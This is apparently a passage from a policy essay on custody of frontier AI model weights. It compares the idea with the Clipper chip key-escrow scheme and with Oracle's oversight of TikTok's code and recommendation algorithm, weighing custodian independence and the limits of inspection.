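It also helps if few people know the code. A custodian of weights could arrange this fairly easily with a key server that releases the key only to attested hardware. But far more people could probably reach the machines running the decrypted model, including many of the engineers at a laboratory.

Weights most clearly fail the remaining condition, that use be rare. The government could go for decades without sending a real unlock code and could tolerate some inconvenience in exercises. A laboratory would need its key whenever it started another machine, perhaps many times a day, so the custodian would face constant pressure to make access automatic. Decrypted weights, unlike a fired warhead, also remain available for further use.

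The allies also differed from an AI laboratory in that they received weapons the United States had built and could lock before delivery. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a foreign data centre is in much the same position as the United States was. A custodian that wants to restrain the developer is in that position only if it has controlled the model since training began.

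## The Clipper chip: encryption keys held by two government agencies

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to put a government-designed encryption chip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The chip would protect calls from eavesdroppers, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key and could decrypt a call when it had legal authority for a wiretap. Two agencies would each hold half of each key. As with the locks on American warheads in Europe, the government could arrange this because it controlled the device before anyone else received it. The agencies had only a deposit copy of the key, since the chip contained it too, so they could help the police listen to a call but could not stop anyone from making one.

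The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a voluntary way to protect private conversations and business secrets without shielding criminals. The plan was also a response to an AT&T product. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T, his employer at the time, had announced a device in 1992 that would encrypt calls on any ordinary telephone. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA quickly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new chip by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices, and AT&T recalled the original version.

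### How the police would decrypt a call

At the start of a secure call, the two telephones agreed on a session key for that call only. Each chip then sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's own permanent key. The chip encrypted the whole block again with a "family key" common to all the chips. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block.

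To listen to a call, the police would take these steps:

1. Record the call, including the access field.
2. Decrypt the field with the family key to find the chip's serial number.
3. Send the serial number to both agencies and certify that the wiretap was lawful.
4. Combine the two halves to recover the chip's permanent key.
5. Use this to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

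The permanent key could unlock every recorded call from that telephone, including calls made before the wiretap order. When a company raised this objection, NIST conceded in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the first chips had no technical control to prevent this. The government promised that the decryption equipment would lose the key when the wiretap's authorisation ended, but with the first model, someone had to delete the key by hand.

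### Splitting a key in two

The agencies' halves combined through an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two numbers one binary digit at a time. If the digits match, the result is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. A four-digit key of 1011 could be split like this:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| First agency's half | 0110 |
| Second agency's half | 1101 |
| Key | 1011 |

An agency that holds 0110 learns nothing about the key. The other half could be any of 16 numbers, and each would produce a different key. If the other half were 0000, the key would be 0110, and if it were 1111, the key would be 1001. Since the halves are random, all 16 keys remain equally likely.

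Cutting the key in half would be much less secure. An agency that knew the first two digits of 1011 would have only four keys to try. Clipper's keys had 80 digits, so a 40-digit piece would have left about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a determined attacker to search. With exclusive-or, each agency would still have had to search all 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible keys. Unlike a threshold scheme, though, this method needs every share to recover the key.

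Splitting each key between two agencies protected it in storage, where each agency also encrypted its half, according to *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994). The split gave less protection at the beginning and end of the process, when the halves had to be brought together. The manufacturer, Mykotronx, programmed each chip in a single session, and one member of the public warned that the second agency's representative could read the first agency's half during it. NIST acknowledged that the chip's original design had not included two-party control, so the government would have to rely on procedures to keep the halves apart.

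### Were the custodians independent?

The White House had promised that "two independent entities" would hold the keys. In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. Both answered to members of the president's cabinet. NIST had also issued the standard for the chip, and the Treasury at the time included the Secret Service, which conducts criminal investigations.

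The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) set out the conditions for releasing keys. A request had to identify the agency and people responsible, certify that the wiretap was lawful, and state its legal basis and duration. A lawyer on the investigation also had to vouch for it. The legal basis was normally a court order, but the custodians had no duty to check it themselves. Having two custodians protected users against a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency, but much less against a false request, because both agencies would receive the same paperwork.

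The escrow system also had no protection against a change in its rules. Congress had not passed a law governing it, so the attorney general could rewrite the procedures alone, perhaps in secret. The procedures, which the Department of Justice (1994) published the same day, gave no rights to people whose calls the government intercepted. Courts could not exclude evidence merely because officials had broken the procedures. A bill introduced that year would have made the government liable for wilful misuse of the keys, but Congress did not pass it.

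In September 1993, officials told congressional staff why they had rejected other custodians, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. The administration had ruled out police and intelligence agencies because the public would not find them credible. It had ruled out private companies because they might not last and because it did not want security to depend on the need to make a profit. The officials admitted that the system was "not really an escrow", since the custodians would owe nothing to the chip's users.

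NIST defended the word "escrow" by quoting a dictionary. The system fits the dictionary's definition only if the custodians count as a third party. When the FBI asked for a key, both custodians belonged to the same executive branch as the FBI, and the telephone's owner was not a party to the agreement.

Critics made this point when NIST asked for comments on its draft standard. Ten of the 22 industry organisations that replied were worried about individual rights, as were 199 of the 276 individuals, and some respondents said the government could not be an independent escrow agent. EFF had collected most of the individuals' messages, so they are weak evidence of wider public opinion. NIST answered that the choice of custodian was a policy question for the attorney general, separate from the technical standard. That was an accurate account of NIST's legal role, but it did not answer the objection.

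Harris (1994), defending the choice for the Justice Department, testified that the custodians had to be used to handling sensitive material and able to respond around the clock, and that it made sense to start with executive agencies, "especially to get the system up and running". NIST told the Senate that a working group was looking at custodians outside the cabinet departments. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told a debate in New York the following January that he didn't think anybody would rule out trustworthy private organisations.

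Some cryptographers wanted the courts to hold the keys. A judge could then have released a key together with the wiretap order, without anyone having to trust the police's own certificate. This raised a constitutional problem because federal courts exist to decide cases, and most of the keys would never be involved in one. Storing them looked more like a job for the executive branch. Another suggestion was for Congress to create an independent agency whose heads the president could not easily dismiss.

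### Why the chip failed

Only AT&T ever made a complete product with the chip. The Justice Department announced that it would buy 9,000 of AT&T's telephones with money from confiscated criminal assets, which required no new appropriation from Congress. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If those 9,000 telephones had been the only ones in use, the running cost would have been almost $1,800 per telephone per year, on top of a price of more than $1,000 each.

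Private customers had better options. As Blaze explains, ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap. Eight industry organisations told NIST that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. NIST replied that the companies could still make other encryption products, but export rules severely restricted the sale of strong ones overseas. Foreigners could get strong encryption despite these rules. When students at MIT released a new version of the encryption program PGP, a researcher in Hamburg had a copy within days and put it on a public server.

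Opposition came from inside the industry as well as from civil liberties groups. A 1993 column in Communications of the ACM listed questions from a group of companies that included IBM, Microsoft, Apple and AT&T itself. The companies asked who the escrow agents would be and why the cipher was secret. NIST answered that publishing the cipher would let people build compatible devices without the escrow feature.

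In 1994 Blaze showed that someone could use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from decrypting the call with the escrowed key. Baker later replied that this took considerable effort and did not call the chip's security into question (quoted in *A history of backdoors*, 2015). He was right about the users' security, but the escrow was meant to guarantee the government's access.

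Blaze thinks the flaw only hastened Clipper's end. Vice President Al Gore wrote a letter in July 1994 that some people took as a retreat, but Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, said that it "represents no change in policy". The administration later promoted similar schemes, some with private custodians, under the name "key recovery". By the end of the decade it had relaxed the export rules, which had been its main way to pressure manufacturers.

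*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic study, lists four explanations for the failure of key escrow: public knowledge of cryptography, legal challenges, conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that researchers have done little to establish how much each mattered. It also cites a 2003 study that attributes the failure to Congress, which was considering a bill to free encryption from such controls. Weak demand seems enough to explain the chip's failure, but Congress probably mattered more in the defeat of the later schemes.

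### The cryptographers' case against key escrow

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) that these later schemes shared Clipper's basic dangers, whoever held the keys. They examined how much it would cost to guarantee the government access to private messages and how much doing so would weaken security, but not whether the government should have that access.

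Critics mainly argue that escrow creates a second way to reach the data, outside the user's control. The police wanted to obtain keys without the owner's knowledge, but the owner is the person most likely to notice a mistake or fraud. Escrow also requires someone to store information that would otherwise disappear. A well-designed telephone can destroy its session key after each call, so that a later theft reveals nothing about earlier conversations. With escrow, a thief who steals the right key years later can decrypt them all.

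The custodian's database would also concentrate the risk. A spy who would not bother to attack one telephone might spend a great deal to steal the keys to millions of them. The custodian's employees could misuse their access out of greed or ideology, or because of blackmail. A whole agency could also misuse the keys, for example to help its country's companies. Splitting the keys makes theft harder, but Abelson and colleagues estimate that it at least doubles the custodians' costs. The equipment that recombines the halves could also be attacked.

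American rules in 1997 made the custodians' work harder by requiring them to answer a request within two hours at any time of day. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send one, and the custodian would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates before releasing anything. Abelson and colleagues thought that mistakes and successful frauds were inevitable at this scale. A custodian could save money by hiring less skilled staff or using a simpler design, but this usually weakened security.

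Many of the same people repeated the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after officials had again called for access to encrypted communications.

### The law-enforcement reply

Officials answered that Clipper gave the police no new powers, because the police would need the same authority to tap a Clipper telephone as any other. Officials also argued that without some form of access, cheap encryption could make lawful wiretaps useless. In *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee*, McConnell (1994), the director of the NSA, argued that the programme served both surveillance and security because the chips also gave users robust encryption.

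One objection was that criminals would buy other encryption products. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use the one code for which the government held the keys, according to Elon University. At the 1993 briefing that EFF described, officials replied that criminals are careless. They accepted that coverage would be incomplete but expected the need for compatible equipment to bring Clipper and a related chip a significant share of the market, which Clipper never won.

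The police coped without escrowed keys for at least a decade. Blaze reports that in 2010 they encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. The police could often find readable messages on a suspect's computer or at a company that handled them. These figures weaken the predictions of the 1990s but do not settle the argument, because they leave out investigations in which the police expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap, and they predate default encryption on many popular messaging services. Abelson and colleagues do not estimate how many crimes access to the keys would help to solve, so their report does not refute the police's argument either.

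### Which objections apply to model weights

The objections about scale mostly do not apply to a custodian that holds the keys to a few frontier models, because it would deal with a handful of laboratories instead of 17,000 police forces. Abelson and colleagues point out that a supervisor in a small business can recognise the person who asks for a key, but that this does not work with strangers. A custodian of weights could know every authorised person by sight. It could also afford much better protection for each key, since even Clipper's $16 million a year would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

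Escrow concentrates risk more for model weights than it did for Clipper. A stolen Clipper key exposed one telephone, but a single stolen key could unlock a whole frontier model for a thief who also had the encrypted file. Dividing the key does not remove the danger from insiders, because someone has to operate the machine that recombines the parts.

Whether the objection to secret access applies depends on the escrow design. A laboratory that had to request its key each time it started a model would know about those key releases. But a government custodian that also held the encrypted weights could decrypt its copy without telling the laboratory. Clipper's release procedures would not have prevented this, because the officials who wanted the key and the officials who held it worked for the same president.

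## TikTok's code and algorithm in the hands of Oracle

Clipper's custodians were government agencies, but a private company can also hold another firm's software and control what code runs. Oracle, an American database and cloud company, has done part of this for the video app TikTok since 2022. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in China, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could make it hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos they saw. The app had about 170 million monthly users in the United States, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard TikTok's case.

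The dispute centres on TikTok's recommendation engine, which uses machine-learning models to choose and rank videos for each user, so Oracle had to protect trained models as well as ordinary code.

In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. TikTok sued, and the two sides paused the case so that TikTok could negotiate an alternative with CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments.

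### What Oracle was to do under Project Texas

TikTok called its alternative Project Texas. In *Project Texas*, Perault and Sacks (2023) describe the plan as TikTok's executives presented it that January, without judging the company's account. TikTok had given money to a research centre that Perault directs.

A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would employ everyone who handled American users' data or moderated what they saw. Its board would report to CFIUS and not to ByteDance. New software would reach American users in five steps:

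1. ByteDance's engineers would write the code and make it available at secure "transparency centers".
2. Oracle would inspect it there, as would a second company that CFIUS had approved.
3. Oracle would compile the app itself, so that the program on people's phones matched the code it had inspected, as CyberScoop explains.
4. Oracle would add a digital signature, without which the software could not run.
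5. Oracle would deliver the app to Apple's and Google's stores, run the rest of the platform in its own cloud, and monitor the data going in and out.

This would have given Oracle control over what ran in the United States, but not exclusive custody of the code. ByteDance kept the original, continued to develop it and used it in other countries, so it needed Oracle only for the American market.

TikTok estimated that USDS would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run, partly because it duplicated departments TikTok already had. TikTok (2024) told the appeals court that it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

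### Did the separation hold?

The government never signed the agreement, but TikTok carried out parts of it. By January 2023 it had moved about half its American staff into USDS, and it said that Oracle had been reviewing the code since August 2022.

Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that employees routinely shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled. He said the plan's defenders were watching the "front door" while the real way in was through employees. Ryan left just as USDS was starting, so he could not say how well it worked later, but another former employee, who stayed until early 2023, confirmed his account.

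David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, made similar claims in a sworn declaration included in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). He cited interviews in which people who knew TikTok's operations said that staff had sent large amounts of restricted American data through Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which ran on servers in China. One tool on Lark let employees in both countries collect information on users in bulk according to their views on subjects such as gun control, abortion and religion. Much of Newman's declaration is classified, so the public cannot weigh all his evidence.

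According to techyes, The Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok began relaxing its limits on data sharing in the spring of 2023, and that managers told American staff to share data with ByteDance employees. The same article quotes a former employee who said the company had done a lot to separate the underlying technology.

TikTok's witnesses disputed that these episodes discredited the plan. Christopher Simkins, who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, pointed out that nobody had signed the agreement, so its full protections had never applied. Will Farrell, USDS's security chief, testified that the recommendation engine for American users was in Oracle's cloud and that USDS staff trained it there.

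Both accounts could be true. Farrell was describing the servers and the algorithm, while the reported leaks went through people and office software. A review of TikTok's code would not have caught them. A custodian of model weights could make the same mistake by guarding only the machines that serve customers while engineers reached the model through backups or debugging tools.

### Why the government rejected the plan

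TikTok sent the government its last full draft on 23 August 2022. Officials replied on 6 March 2023 that they would accept only a sale.

Newman objected mainly that some American data would still go to China and that ByteDance's executives would still influence the American business. He also doubted that anyone could detect violations. TikTok's employees can promote a video by hand, which is called "heating". They could do this for an advertiser or for the Chinese government, and Newman argued that even a perfect review of the code could not establish why they had done it. Simkins replied that USDS would have to approve every promotion, and that each would leave records for Oracle to audit. That would make secret promotion harder, but someone would still have to recognise propaganda among the approved videos.

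The two men also disagreed about the plan's "kill switch", which let the government halt the app. Newman said officials could use it only for a list of specific violations, such as running code that Oracle had not reviewed, and not merely because intelligence reports worried them. Simkins answered that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, and that a halt would take effect within three days. Oracle could also suspend the service by itself over a problem in the code, but either kind of halt would be useful only if someone noticed the problem in time.

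Newman's last reason was that the government did not trust ByteDance. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor whom TikTok had hired as an expert, replied that outside monitors exist to make up for a lack of trust. He noted that the government had accepted them even for Chinese companies that had committed national security crimes. Weber's reply is a good one where violations are visible, but Newman argued that many of TikTok's violations would not be visible.

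Axios (2024) reported that TikTok's lawyers complained that CFIUS had backed away from the talks in August 2022 without explanation. Newman listed meetings and requests for information that continued into 2023. But Farrell said the officials had never raised several objections that Newman later made in court, including that the kill switch was too narrow. Farrell added that TikTok would have discussed changes.

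### The 2024 law and the joint venture

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The hosting ban would have applied to Oracle. The law treats a company as under foreign control if owners from China or another "foreign adversary" hold at least 20% of it. The president must also determine that a sale rules out any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it the next month. After returning to office, President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

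Under a deal TikTok announced on 23 January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over data security and content moderation in the United States. American investors hold a majority, but ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit, and is still the largest shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). The leading new investors are Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX. TikTok's existing American companies kept advertising, marketing and online shopping. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* says that some American employees went to a separate company that ByteDance owns.

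White House officials said in September 2025 that Oracle would license a copy of the algorithm, according to Fortune's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). Legis1 reports that in the final deal the joint venture holds the licence instead, and ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property. The venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud, according to the announcement reproduced by Silver Lake.

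| | Project Texas, 2022 draft | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American security company | ByteDance, through TikTok | Mostly American investors; ByteDance has 19.9% |
| Owner of the algorithm | ByteDance | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Who trains it for American users | USDS | The joint venture |
| Who reviews the code | Oracle, USDS and a second inspector | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
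| Oracle's financial interest | Fees | Fees and shares |

Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the result looks much like what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) had reported the same criticism before the deal closed. Ownership did change, but ByteDance, the company officials distrusted, still owns the algorithm.

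In a letter to the joint venture, Senator Edward Markey argues that the licence is exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had prohibited (Markey, 2026). In practice, the president's approval settled whether the licence could go ahead. Markey had opposed the 2024 law and wanted TikTok to stay online. He complained in May that the venture had disclosed little in its first four months. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over its code once or still oversaw it, and which company would train each licensed model. He also put questions to Oracle, according to PYMNTS's *US Senator Questions TikTok Restructuring Deal* (2026). His letter cites no evidence that ByteDance has manipulated the new service.

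The executive branch has grown more relaxed about TikTok. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that the administration could use the app again despite an earlier law banning it from official devices. Masnick, Bode and Gellis criticise this reasoning in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, because ByteDance still owns part of the company and users still have the same app.

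### What makes a custodian independent

Oracle was not a neutral inspector, because it also hosted TikTok's platform and risked losing a large customer if it refused to approve an update. Under the draft agreement, TikTok would also have paid for Oracle's work and for the other monitors. Companies routinely pay their own auditors, and the draft provided some protection by letting the government halt the app if TikTok stopped paying Oracle. A safer arrangement would fund inspection through a levy or advance payment and bar the inspector from selling the depositor anything else.

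Oracle's shares in the joint venture give it a second reason to avoid conflict. If it found a serious flaw and insisted on stopping the service, it would now reduce the value of its own investment. A custodian of model weights should own no part of the laboratory that developed them. That would exclude several obvious candidates, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

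These rules make it harder to find a custodian with enough technical skill. Simkins thought Oracle qualified because of its decades of experience with complex data and its long history of government work. Newman told the court that the job needed far more resources than Oracle and the government had combined. The companies best able to run and inspect a frontier model are mostly its developer's suppliers, investors or competitors. A custodian could hire specialists, as TikTok did in 2024 when it hired three security firms as inspectors, but the custodian would have to choose them itself.

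The draft's strongest provisions covered whom the custodian served. The directors of USDS would have owed a legal duty to the United States government, not to ByteDance. Oracle would have had to report any actual or potential violation to the government within a day. The 2026 announcement calls Oracle the joint venture's "Trusted Security Partner", which suggests the venture is now Oracle's client. The venture's chief executive and security chief both came from TikTok, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*.

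A custodian's duty to the government protects the public only while officials want to enforce it. One administration rejected Oracle as the main safeguard, and the next accepted it as a part-owner. If the law also required the custodian to report to Congress or a court, that protection would depend less on who was president.

### How much can a custodian inspect?

TikTok's code had 2 billion lines in 2022, by ByteDance's count, which Newman compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years, even if ByteDance changed nothing in the meantime.

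Simkins called the comparison misleading because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. At the pace implied by Oracle's estimate, reviewing the app alone would take about ten days. The draft committed Oracle to finishing its first review of all the code in 180 days, which is possible only if people do not read most of it. Automated tools would scan the code and compare borrowed open-source parts with the public originals, and people would read selected sections. After the first review, Oracle could focus on changes between versions.

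This is how the industry normally works, and Newman's standard of "perfect review" was too strict. But the faster method may not have worked well. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says earlier audits stalled because there was so much code. In May 2026, Markey was still asking whether the venture had finished reviewing what ByteDance originally licensed to it.

Markey also imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change inside an urgent security fix. The venture would have to either release the fix quickly and risk missing the change, or inspect it thoroughly and leave users exposed in the meantime. A custodian of weights would face the same choice if a developer said that a new version closed a dangerous gap in its model's safeguards.

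Model weights are much harder to inspect than code. A model with a trillion weights has 500 numbers for every line of TikTok's code, but the main difficulty is that a single number has no meaning a reviewer could check. Comparing versions helps little, because even brief further training can slightly change most of the weights. Researchers can work out some of what a model does internally, but they cannot certify from its weights that it is harmless.

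Simkins told the court that the code review was meant to stop anyone from secretly tampering with TikTok's engine once it was running. It was not necessarily meant to establish how the engine chose videos, since that depended largely on content and users' behaviour. A custodian of model weights could guard against tampering in a similar way, by reviewing the software around the model and using a digital fingerprint to confirm that the version it tested is the version in use. To judge the model itself, the custodian would have to test how it behaves, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

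The joint venture's solution is to retrain the algorithm on data it controls. Markey asked whether this meant retraining the whole recommendation system or only parts of it. If the venture only adjusted models that ByteDance had already trained, some of the old behaviour could survive. To replace a frontier model's weights completely, a custodian would have to pay for the training run again, and would probably have to get the code and methods from the laboratory.
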